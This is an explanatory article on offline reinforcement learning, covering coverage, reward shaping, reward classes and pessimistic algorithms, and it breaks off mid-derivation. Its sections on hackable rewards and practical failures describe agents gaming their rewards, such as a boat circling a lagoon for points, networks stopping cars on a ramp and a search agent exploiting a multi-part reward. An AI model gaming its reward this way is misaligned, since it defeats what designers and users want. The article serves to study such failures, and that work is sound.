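# Learning good behaviour from an imperfect reward by shaping the training data

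## Rewards, policies and training data

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring what it does. Designers use this score, called the reward, to express what they want. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports that agents often learned to make a simulated one-legged figure hop forward even when the researchers reversed the reward.

The details of the task make this odd. The figure, called the hopper, has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot, and the agent moves it by applying torque at three hinges. According to *Can we hop in general?* (2024), the usual reward combines a bonus for staying roughly upright, a bonus for forward speed and a small penalty for large torques, and the episode ends when the hopper topples. With the reward reversed, the agent loses points for every moment it stands and for moving forward. A policy that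 maximised the reversed reward would tip over at once or hurry backwards. The explanation lies in the data the agents learned from and the caution of the learning algorithm.

### States, actions and returns

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the basic terms with a thermostat that keeps a room at 70°F. The *state* is the situation in which the agent must act, here the temperature of the room. The *action* is what the agent does in that state, here turning the heater on or off. The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, here +1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A simple policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The environment, which the agent can influence only through its actions, determines how fast the room warms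 or cools. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, the setup is a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning.

A single step's reward is a poor guide to action. Heating a very cold room earns nothing now and several points later, so the agent has to look at the sum of rewards over time, the *return*. The usual objective is the expected discounted return of a policy π:

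$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2) + \dots\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward function, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the possible random outcomes while the agent follows π. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. As Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, it serves two purposes. It keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. For example, if no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, the return cannot exceed 100. It also makes early rewards count for more than late ones. With γ at 0.99, a single reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts. We can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the process stops after the current step, so an agent with γ at 0.99 has a horizon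 of about 100 steps.

The *value* of an action in a state is the same sum, started from that state and action. Many algorithms estimate these values from data and then favour actions with high estimates, so errors in the estimates cause errors in behaviour.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the reward function defines what an agent should do and the algorithm determines how to do it. The hopper agents do not fit this description. Something other than the reward must have influenced what they ended up doing, and the data is the obvious candidate.

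### Where the data come from

In *online* learning, the agent produces its own data. It takes an action, observes the next state and the reward, and adjusts its policy, so each version of the policy generates experience for the next. Some online algorithms also store experience from earlier versions, but they keep adding to it.

*Offline* learning starts from a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states, recorded while another policy, the *behaviour policy*, acted in the environment. The agent trains only on this dataset and does not act until training is over. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) say the main reason to accept this restriction is that people are part of the environment in clinical trials or online teaching. Accurate simulators of patients and students are hard to build, and an agent that learned by acting would have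 to experiment on real people while it still knew very little. Hospitals already have records of which treatments doctors chose and what followed.

This restriction makes it harder for the agent to do better than the doctors in the record. To improve on them, it must sometimes act differently, and then it needs to know what would have happened if a patient had received the other drug, which it cannot test. The further the new policy departs from the old one, the more the agent meets situations unlike those in its training data, a problem known as *distributional shift*. If the record contains no example of a good outcome, the agent may have no way to discover one.

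In online learning, the reward helps determine the data, because an agent trained on the wrong reward goes to the wrong places and gathers its experience there. In offline learning, the states and actions are recorded before anyone chooses a training reward. This is the important difference for the hopper puzzle. Li and colleagues could therefore change the rewards in a dataset without altering the recorded behaviour that the agents learned from. The only other change they made to the hopper data when training on wrong rewards was to remove the terminal transitions, which record the steps at which a fall ended an episode.

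*Behaviour cloning* also works from a fixed dataset, but ignores rewards. It uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the recorded action from the recorded state, treating that action as the right answer. This makes good sense if an expert produced the data.

Even then, small errors can accumulate. Suppose a clone errs in 1% of the states in its training data, and an episode lasts 100 steps. A single mistake can carry the clone into a state that the expert never visited, where the 1% figure no longer applies, and the clone may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. Levine and colleagues show that the best general bound on the number of mistakes therefore grows with the square of the episode's length. Apart from a constant, the bound here is 100 × 100 × 0.01, or 100 mistakes, so it allows a mistake at every step. If the learner could visit new states itself and obtain correct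 actions there, the bound would fall to about one mistake, but this would require collecting new data.

*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is less critical of cloning on this point. It says that cloning largely prevents distributional shift, but that a clone often cannot surpass the policy it copies. The two judgements are compatible, because each of the clone's actions stays close to the data but the small departures can still add up over a long episode. Offline reinforcement learning is meant to improve on the recorded behaviour, so it needs a way to tell the better parts of the record from the worse, which the reward normally provides.

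### Support and coverage

We can define the remaining terms with an invented log from the thermostat. The log covers a long period in which somebody worked the heater by hand, not always attentively, and it groups temperatures as cold, comfortable or hot. Each entry below is a share of all recorded steps.

| Room | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20% | 20% |
| Comfortable | 10% | 40% |
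| Hot | 0% | 10% |

The whole table is the *data distribution*, written μ(s, a), which gives each state-action pair's share of the data. Its *support* is the set of pairs with a share above zero, here five of the six. Nobody ran the heater in a hot room, so a learner that has only the log has no evidence about what would follow, although a person could guess.

*Coverage* is the extent to which the data contain what a particular policy would do. Suppose that in this house one step of heating turns a cold room comfortable and a comfortable room hot. Without heating, a hot room becomes comfortable, a cold room stays cold, and a comfortable room has an even chance of staying comfortable or turning cold. A policy that heats the room only when it is cold will, in the long run, spend two thirds of its steps in a comfortable room with the heater off and one third in a cold room with the heater on.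 The log contains many steps of both kinds.

Jiang and Xie measure coverage with a ratio. For each pair, divide the share of the policy's own steps, $d^\pi(s,a)$, by the share in the data, and take the largest result:

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

For the policy that heats only a cold room, both ratios are about 1.7. A policy that never switches the heater off will soon be heating a hot room, where the share in the data is zero, so its ratio is infinite and the log does not cover it. Among policies with finite ratios, a lower ratio means better coverage. In Jiang and Xie's guarantees, the bound on the error in a policy's estimated return grows with the square root of $C_\pi/n$, where $n$ is the number of records. A policy with a ratio of 17 would therefore need ten times as many records as one with a ratio of 1.7 to get the same guarantee.

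Some theoretical results require the data to cover every policy the agent might choose, which is a demanding condition for an ordinary record. Others require only *single-policy coverage*, meaning that the data cover one good policy. The thermostat log meets this weaker condition. Li and colleagues also assume single-policy coverage in their theory, where the policy covered must be the best one.

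Cloning and offline reinforcement learning can also produce different policies from this log. The heater's operator kept the room comfortable half the time. A clone copies the operator's habits, leaving the heater off in half of the cold steps and switching it on in a fifth of the comfortable ones, so it does no better. An offline learner with the right reward can pick the better action in each row and keep the room comfortable two thirds of the time, although nobody in the log followed that policy consistently.

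### The same terms for language models

In a language model, the state is the prompt, the action is the model's reply, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible reply. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on training methods, formalizes this in two ways. The first treats each token (a word or a piece of one) as an action, so the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The second treats the whole response as a single action, after which the episode ends. In the second version there are no later steps to plan for, because the reply does not determine the next prompt. Lambert notes that implementations usually set γ to 1, which is harmless when episodes are finite. Conversations of several turns again involve many steps, as in the thermostat and hopper examples.

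A bigger difference is that the thermostat's agent begins by acting at random, whereas a language model starts reinforcement learning after *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text. Pretraining is much like behaviour cloning, with the writers of the text as the behaviour policy, and it supplies the starting policy for reinforcement learning. In one of Lambert's examples, the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B has to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produces the right name, then continues with unrelated scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

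During reinforcement learning the model usually writes its own responses, so the starting policy takes over part of the role that the dataset plays offline. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) adapts coverage to this setting by defining it as the probability that the pretrained model gives to high-quality responses, and argues that this coverage is necessary and sufficient for later training to succeed. The same holds for the simpler method of sampling many responses and keeping the best. A batch of 100 contains at least one good response about 63% of the time if one response in a hundred is good, but only about 1% of the time if one in ten thousand is. In the second case, selecting the best response will seldom produce a good one, even with a perfect reward.

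Two kinds of reward are the most common. In training on human preferences, people compare two responses and choose one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. In training on automatically checked answers, a program checks the model's answer, such as the solution to a maths problem, and the model receives a reward only if the answer is correct. Lambert calls the reward in preference training "at best a proxy objective", since it stands in for something nobody has measured directly.

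Designers also make major decisions about data. For Tülu 3, they had to decide what to include in three sets: about a million examples for the model to imitate, about a million pairs of responses for preference training, and about 10,000 prompts for training on checked answers.

### Changing the reward or changing the data

The *true reward* is the score that captures what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. The *training reward* is the score the agent trains on. *Regret* is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy. In the thermostat example, the person who worked the heater earned half a point per step and the best policy earned two thirds, so the person's regret was one sixth of a point per step.

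Suppose the training reward is reversed, so that the learner loses a point when the room is comfortable. With the full log, the best policy under this reward leaves the heater off and lets the room go cold and stay cold, and a fifth of the log consists of this behaviour. If we delete the records of a cold room with the heater off and of a comfortable room with the heater on, a learner restricted to the remaining state-action pairs can only turn the heater on in a cold room and leave it off in a comfortable one. Its regret is therefore zero whether the training reward is correct, reversed or absent.

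The example is contrived. It assumes a learner that keeps to its data and someone who knew which records to delete, and who apparently already knew a good deal about the true reward. Li and colleagues nevertheless claim something similar for real algorithms and many benchmark datasets. They describe offline learning as "doubly robust", meaning that if the algorithm is cautious enough and the data cover the best policy, either a correct reward or a favourable dataset is enough for near-optimal behaviour.

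A designer who doubts the training reward can try to correct it, or can keep it and change the data. Changing the data is enough if the agent's policy still has low regret under the true reward. The question is for which datasets, learning algorithms and errors in the training reward this holds.

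## What makes a reward wrong

Comparing the values of the training reward with those of the true reward is a poor way to tell whether the training reward is wrong. An agent can learn the same policy from two rewards that differ in every value, and opposite behaviour from two that are almost identical.

### Evaluating and guiding

A reward normally does two jobs at once, which Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, separate. The designer has an *objective reward*, which evaluates the agent's behaviour. The agent has a reward of its own, which guides its learning or planning. These are the true reward and the training reward. The designer's problem is then to choose, from a set of candidates, the training reward that leads to the most true reward:

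$$R^* = \arg\max_{R}\; J_{\text{true}}(\pi_R)$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the policy the agent ends up following when $R$ guides it.

A training reward can differ from the true reward without being wrong, because the true reward is not always the best one to train on. Suppose a planner looks only three moves ahead in a maze where the nearest food is ten moves away. If it is rewarded only for reaching food, every move looks equally good. It will probably find the food sooner if it also gets a small reward for entering places it has not visited recently. Bratman and colleagues tested bonuses of this kind and found that a designer with limited computing power did better by using some of it to search for a good training reward than by using all of it to pursue the true one.

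### Changing every number and no ranking

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a large family of harmless changes, known as *potential-based shaping*. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its *potential*. Then add to each reward the discounted potential of the next state, minus the potential of the present one:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

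To see why this is harmless, add up the extra terms over an episode that passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and discounting shrinks whatever remains at the far end to nothing. *STARC* (2023), a paper on measuring how far apart two rewards are, states the result for whole policies:

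$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

The agent does not choose where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and no policy overtakes another.

Suppose every state in the thermostat problem has a potential of 1,000 and γ is 0.99. Each reward falls by 10, so +1 becomes −9 and 0 becomes −10. Every return falls by 1,000, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The hopper's episodes can end, so if we only subtracted 10 from every step, the agent could reduce its total penalty by falling over at once. Shaping prevents this by fixing the potential of a terminal state at zero. With the same numbers, the fall then carries a penalty of 1,000 points, exactly the discounted total of losing 10 points a step for ever.

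A bonus that looks sensible can easily break the rule. Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, gives the example of a bicycle that moves forward or back along a row of four places. The bicycle loses a point for each move and earns 100 for the last move, into the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every forward move. Moving forward and then back now earns 2 − 1 = 1 point instead of losing 2. Without discounting, a bicycle that goes back and forth forever collects unlimited points, which is more than it would earn by reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 at each place, moving back loses an extra 3 points, so going forward and back loses 2 points again. Klassen quotes a 1998 report of the same mistake in a harder bicycle task. The researchers rewarded the agent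 for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

The 3-point bonus is small beside the 100 points for the goal, yet it changes the best policy. The potential of 1,000 changes nothing.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any change other than shaping or multiplying the reward by a positive constant may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless we know more about the environment. For a known environment, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives the exact condition. Two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if they differ by shaping, positive scaling and a third kind of change, *S′-redistribution*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines this as any change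 that preserves the average reward of each action in each state, taken over the possible next states. It allows any change to the reward for a transition that cannot happen. We could give the thermostat a million points for taking the room from cold to hot in one step without changing the ranking, because in that house heating a cold room only makes it comfortable.

### Rewards that can reverse a ranking

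Few training rewards are shaped copies of the true reward. A designer might settle for less, and ask only that a policy with more training reward never has less true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a definition. Two rewards are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

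Otherwise they are *unhackable*. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable training reward may ignore some distinctions as long as it reverses none.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, where each clean room adds one point to the true reward. Suppose the training reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. The robot has no incentive to clean the kitchen, but switching to a combination with a higher training reward never lowers the true reward, so the two rewards are unhackable. If the training reward counts only the attic, they are hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 in training and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the second plan has twice the true reward.

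Even the safe version fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans just the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. If the training reward counts only the attic and bedroom, the first robot earns 1 and the second earns 0.9 on average, although their true average rewards are 1 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that something like this always happens. Take any environment with finitely many states and actions, and consider all stochastic policies. If two rewards are unhackable on this set, then either one of them gives every policy the same value or the two rank all policies alike. The reason lies in how returns depend on behaviour. If $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, then

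$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are these visit counts, and each reward as a direction in the same space. A policy's return is how far its point lies along the reward's direction. If two rewards point in different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. Stochastic policies fill a region with room for small steps in every direction the environment permits, so this step leads to another available policy.

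The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, meaning those within a fixed margin of the best one, however small the margin. It also applies to the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. Both sets contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

Finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies, are different because there are gaps between the policies. For these sets, Skalse and colleagues found that an unhackable training reward always exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true one. Their proof gradually moves the true reward towards another reward that reverses part of its ranking, and stops when two policies first tie, before any pair has changed places. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original proof needed but did not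 state, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a second reward can only agree with the first, reverse it or give both policies the same value.

The definition is strict because it counts every reversal, however small and however unlikely the agent is to find it. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a policy that did so would have a low training reward and a high true one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard too restrictive and looks for a more forgiving definition. The theorem is still useful because it shows how much depends on the set of policies.

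### The same reward with different policies available

Suppose that, in the thermostat log, the training reward takes away a point for every step with the heater on, while the true reward is still given for a comfortable room. With the full log, the best policy under the training reward never uses the heater, so in the long run the agent gets no true reward.

Suppose we now delete the records of a cold room with the heater off. An agent that keeps to the remaining data must heat a cold room, and can choose only whether to heat a comfortable one. If it always does, the heater runs for half of all steps and the room is comfortable for half. If it never does, the heater runs for a third of the steps and the room is comfortable for two thirds. Policies that sometimes heat a comfortable room fall in between, and the less often they do so, the less the heater runs and the more often the room is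 comfortable. The rewards for saving electricity and for keeping the room comfortable now rank the available policies in the same order, although we have changed neither reward.

The reversed reward is still wrong on this smaller dataset because it favours heating the comfortable room. It becomes harmless only when those records are removed too. Skalse and colleagues reach a more general version of this conclusion. Almost any training reward is hackable on the full set of policies, so they say designers have to limit the policies, limit the optimisation or stop relying on optimised rewards.

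### Failures in practice

In well-known failures of reward design, the agent reaches a policy that the designer had not considered. The classic case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress around it. OpenAI's researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming that it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

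The score is probably a fair measure of how well people play, since nearly all of them try to finish. It failed for a policy that hardly any human player would follow. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations as one remedy, which would mostly show boats completing the course.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens as an agent becomes able to learn a wider range of policies. They wrote nine faulty training rewards for four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin dosing for a diabetic patient. They then trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward, with the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest. For five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. For four of those five, it fell suddenly, at the size where the networks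 switched to a different kind of behaviour.

One of the sudden falls happened where cars join a highway from a ramp. The designer wanted short commutes, but the training reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the cars on the highway, which far outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

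Four of the nine rewards measured the right things with the wrong weights, and only one of these reduced the true reward. Another four measured the wrong thing, such as speed in place of commuting time, and three of these reduced the true reward. The last measured speed only near the merge, and it also reduced the true reward. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that measuring the right quantity matters more than getting the weights roughly right.

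Pan and colleagues also checked whether their training rewards had been bad from the start. Most of them correlated positively with the true reward over 30 runs of a policy, and the correlation was higher early in training than at the end. A designer who checked the training reward against early behaviour would have found little wrong with it.

Language models show the same pattern. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training on automatically checked answers, Verma (2026) reports a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma also describes a search agent that exploited a reward with several components. The fix was to make the reward conditional on a correct answer, because in a plain sum, points for other things can make up for a wrong answer.

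Training on human preferences has a similar weakness, for which *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple model. The reward for a reply $z$ to a prompt $x$ is a mixture of how acceptable the reply really is, $q$, and a spurious feature, $s$, that people happened to favour when they compared replies:

$$r(x,z) = \alpha\,q(x,z) + (1-\alpha)\,s(x,z)$$

Suppose one reply has $q = 0.8$ and $s = 0.2$, and another has $q = 0.6$ and $s = 1$. The better reply gets the higher reward only if $α$ is above 0.8. At $α = 0.7$, the reward still mostly measures acceptability, but training on it pushes the model towards the worse reply. The same reward would do no harm if the model never produced replies with much of the spurious feature.

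### The case for an accurate reward

These failures can reasonably be read as an argument for getting the reward right. To do better than the people whose behaviour was recorded, or to act well in a new setting, an agent needs a way to compare behaviours that nobody has tried, and an accurate reward provides one. Skalse and colleagues note that supporters of learned rewards make this argument, and it is stronger for a reward that is correct.

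The more important argument is that restricting the available policies works only until an agent is capable enough to get past the restriction. In the highway experiment, the small networks behaved well because they had not found the policy of stopping on the ramp, and networks with more capacity found it. Bratman and colleagues cite a related result, that an agent without limits does no better with any other training reward than with the true one. The planner in the maze needed a bonus for exploring only because it could not plan far enough ahead. When a reward ranks every policy correctly, a more thorough search for high reward can only help, but when the reward is faulty, the search may find a bad policy that scores well, like the one in the lagoon.

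An accurate reward is sometimes easy to write but hard to learn from. For CoastRunners, it could be a point for finishing the race, with a deduction for time. But an agent that starts by steering at random may never finish, so it may never receive the point. Shaping offers limited help. According to Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, it leaves the average update of a common family of algorithms unchanged and can make the updates noisier. They propose keeping the simple accurate reward and adding the designer's hints to it, with adjustable weights. An inner loop trains a policy on the mixture. An outer loop evaluates that policy by the accurate reward alone and adjusts the weights, lowering a hint's weight to zero if it is misleading, so a bad hint does little lasting damage.

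All of this depends on having an accurate reward that someone can evaluate on new behaviour. That is realistic for a boat race or a maths problem, but much less so for what people want from an assistant or a household robot, even if any goal can be expressed as a reward to maximise (the "reward hypothesis"). Skalse and colleagues argue that a reward for a narrow task will be hackable with respect to people's broader values, and that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable too. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

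### Reward classes

If designers often cannot tell exactly how their reward is wrong, it makes sense to ask how many different rewards would have been good enough. A *reward class* is a stated set of training rewards. *Reward-class learning* means getting good behaviour from any member of the set. For a dataset $D$ and a learning algorithm that turns $D$ and a reward $r$ into a policy $\pi_{D,r}$, the quantity to keep small is the largest regret over the class $\mathcal{R}$:

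$$\sup_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left[ J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{D,r}) \right]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the true reward. With a larger class, the designer needs to know less about the true reward when writing the training reward, but learning good behaviour depends more on the data and the algorithm.

The true reward and all rewards that differ from it only by shaping form a small class. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) treats these rewards as equivalent and notes that they remain so if the agent moves to an environment with different dynamics. Any algorithm that reliably finds the best policy for its reward will succeed with every reward in this class, and the data only need to be good enough to learn from.

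A larger class contains every reward that ranks the policies covered by the data in the same order as the true reward. These rewards may be badly wrong about everything else. The class changes when the designer changes the data. For example, the penalty for using electricity belongs to it only if the designer deletes the first set of records from the thermostat log. Membership is useful only if the agent keeps to the policies that the data cover.

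The largest class contains all *bounded* rewards, those whose values stay within a finite limit. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* observes, this is typically the only restriction the theory places on a reward. The class includes a reward of zero everywhere, random numbers and the true reward with its sign reversed. An agent that could choose any policy and maximised one of these rewards would often behave very badly. Low regret over the whole class therefore has to come from the data and the algorithm. Li and colleagues propose to measure that contribution by training offline algorithms on wrong rewards as well as the true one, and using the results on the wrong rewards to score the dataset's bias.

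## Why a cautious learner stays within its data

An offline learner that always picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to choose actions that its data barely covers, because those actions often have the highest estimates. Pessimistic algorithms lower these estimates. If they lower them enough, the learner stays with actions that the data covers well, even when other actions would earn a higher training reward.

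### Why rarely tried actions look good

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) explains the problem using the case of a single decision. The learner has a record of actions and noisy rewards, and estimates each action's value as its average recorded reward. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 1, an average over $n$ records has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

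Suppose one action has a true average reward of 0.5 and 100 records, while ten others each have a true average of 0 and one record. The estimate for the good action will be close to 0.5. Each poor action's estimate is a single noisy reward, which has about a 31% chance of being above 0.5, so at least one of the ten will look better than the good action about 97% of the time.

Each estimate is correct on average, so the trouble comes from picking the highest. Jin and colleagues call this effect *spurious correlation*, because the learner's policy and its estimation errors depend on the same data. Their analysis takes the training reward to be the true one. Let $\iota_h(s,a)$ be the amount by which the learner underestimates a pair at step $h$, given its own estimates for the next step. If the learner $\hat\pi$ always takes the action with the highest estimate, its regret over $H$ steps is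 at most

$$-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h(s_h,a_h)] \;+\; \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h(s_h,a_h)]$$

The first sum measures overestimation along the learner's own path, and the second measures underestimation along the path of the best policy $\pi^*$. In the single decision, the second sum averages to zero because the best policy does not depend on which rewards happened to come up. The first does not, because the learner chose its path for its high estimates.

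Problems with many steps make this worse. The learner usually estimates an action's value as its reward plus the estimated value of the next state, a practice called *bootstrapping*. One overrated action then raises the estimates of all the actions that lead to it. A neural network adds another source of error because it outputs a value for every action, including those with no records. An offline learner cannot try the overrated action during training and correct its estimate, as an online learner soon would.

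The learner could avoid bootstrapping by reweighting whole episodes according to how likely the new policy is to produce them. Jiang and Xie show why this works badly over many steps. If the behaviour policy chooses between two actions at random, only about one recorded episode in a million matches a given deterministic policy for 20 steps. Learners therefore usually need value estimates for long problems, despite the errors in those estimates.

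### Pessimistic value iteration

*Pessimism* means giving low value to actions whose consequences the data do not show. The offline method of Jin and colleagues subtracts a penalty from an action's estimated value, and the penalty is larger where there are fewer records. Many online algorithms instead add a term of the same form to encourage exploration.

Their algorithm, *pessimistic value iteration*, works backwards from the end of an episode of $H$ steps. For a problem with finitely many states and actions, Li and colleagues write it as follows:

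1. Set the value of every state after the last step to zero.
2. At step $h$, starting with the last, count the records $n_h(s,a)$ of each state-action pair.
3. If a pair has records, average the reward plus the value of the next state over them, then subtract a penalty:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \frac{1}{n_h(s,a)}\sum_{i}\left[r_i + \hat V_{h+1}(s'_i)\right] - \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n_h(s,a)}}$$

4. If a pair has no records, give it the lowest permitted value, $V_{\min,h}$.
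5. In each state, choose the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$ and use its value as the value of the state.
6. Move to the step before and repeat.

The algorithm also keeps every estimate within a fixed range. The constant β sets the degree of pessimism. In the earlier example, setting β to 3 lowers the estimate for the good action by 0.3 and the estimate for each poor action by 3. A poor action is then chosen only if its single reward was above about 3.2, and the chance of this happening for at least one of the ten is less than 1%.

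For the general guarantee, Jin and colleagues require a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ that, with high probability, is at least as large as the estimation error for every pair at every step. The learner then never overestimates, so the first sum in the bound cannot be positive. What remains is

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1) + \dots + \Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\right]$$

The factor of two arises because noise can push an estimate down by up to Γ before the algorithm subtracts another Γ.

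The average in this bound is taken only over the situations and actions that the best policy would encounter. The data must therefore contain plenty of records of what the best policy would do, but it can contain very little about bad actions, because the penalty keeps the learner away from them. This is why single-policy coverage can be enough. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in problems where the rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

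A penalty that is larger than necessary also discourages good actions that happen to be rare in the data. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes a penalty of order $H/\sqrt{n}$ as overly pessimistic, since it allows for outcomes that vary over the full range of returns. The alternative is to base the penalty on the variance of what follows each action. If an episode has $H = 100$ steps, there are $n = 100$ records, and the return after some action has a standard deviation of 5, then the first penalty is 10 and the variance-based one is 0.5, ignoring constants.

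The lowest value an estimate can take also matters. Jin and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1 and never let an estimate fall below zero. This is sensible for ordinary use, but if the training reward is zero everywhere, recorded and unrecorded actions all get an estimate of zero. Li and colleagues therefore lower the floor to the lowest possible return minus $\beta(H-h+1)$ minus 1. The penalty for a recorded action is at most $\beta$, so the penalties over the remaining $H-h+1$ steps total at most $\beta(H-h+1)$. If the learner can follow a recorded action with other recorded actions until the end of the episode, that action will always have a higher estimate than an unrecorded one.

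### Other forms of pessimism

Several other algorithms subtract penalties from values. VI-LCB, which is for problems with discounting, closely resembles the method above. MOPO learns a model of the environment from the data, then trains a policy in that model and subtracts a penalty where the model is uncertain. CQL modifies the training rule to lower value estimates.

Pruning removes unfamiliar actions from consideration. PQI estimates how often each state-action pair occurs in the data and ignores pairs below a threshold. MOReL applies the same idea to a learned model. It compares several models that fit the data and marks a pair as unknown if their predictions for it differ too much. In training, an unknown pair sends the agent to an artificial state with a very low reward and no exit.

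ATAC and PSPI use an *adversarial critic*. For each policy, the critic assigns values to actions that make the policy look as bad as possible while still roughly fitting the recorded rewards and transitions. The learner then chooses the policy whose worst case is best. In the thermostat log, nobody ran the heater in a hot room, so the critic can give that pair the lowest value in its range. Heating a cold room makes up a fifth of the log, so the critic has much less freedom there. PSPI's critic minimises the policy's estimated return, whereas ATAC's critic minimises the policy's estimated advantage over the behaviour policy. Both algorithms have a setting for how closely the critic must fit the data, and loosening it makes them more pessimistic.

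Some offline algorithms instead penalise a policy for departing from the recorded behaviour.

### The constrained problem

Li and colleagues argue that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm solves a problem that nobody wrote into it. Let $J_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ be a policy's discounted return under the training reward $\tilde r$, and let $T_{\text{out}}(\pi)$ be the expected discounted number of steps it spends outside the support:

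$$T_{\text{out}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}[\mu(s_t,a_t)=0]\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the data contain no share of the pair and 0 otherwise. The implicit problem is then

$$\max_\pi J_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad T_{\text{out}}(\pi)\le 0$$

The number of steps outside cannot be negative, so the constraint rules out any policy with a chance of leaving the support. The learner maximises the training reward among the remaining policies. Li and colleagues call the tendency to stay within the support over the long run the *survival instinct*.

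An invented example shows why the long run matters. An agent in state A can choose "steady" or "rush", and the discount factor is 0.9. Steady keeps the agent in A, with a true reward of 1 and a training reward of 0. Rush moves it to state B and earns a training reward of 1, but the true reward is 0 for that move and every step after it. The data include both actions in A but none in B, because recording always stops when the agent reaches B.

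Rushing is itself a recorded action, but every step after it lies outside the data. If the learner assumes a penalty of $R$ for each of those steps, the value of rushing is

$$1 - R\,(0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots) = 1 - 9R$$

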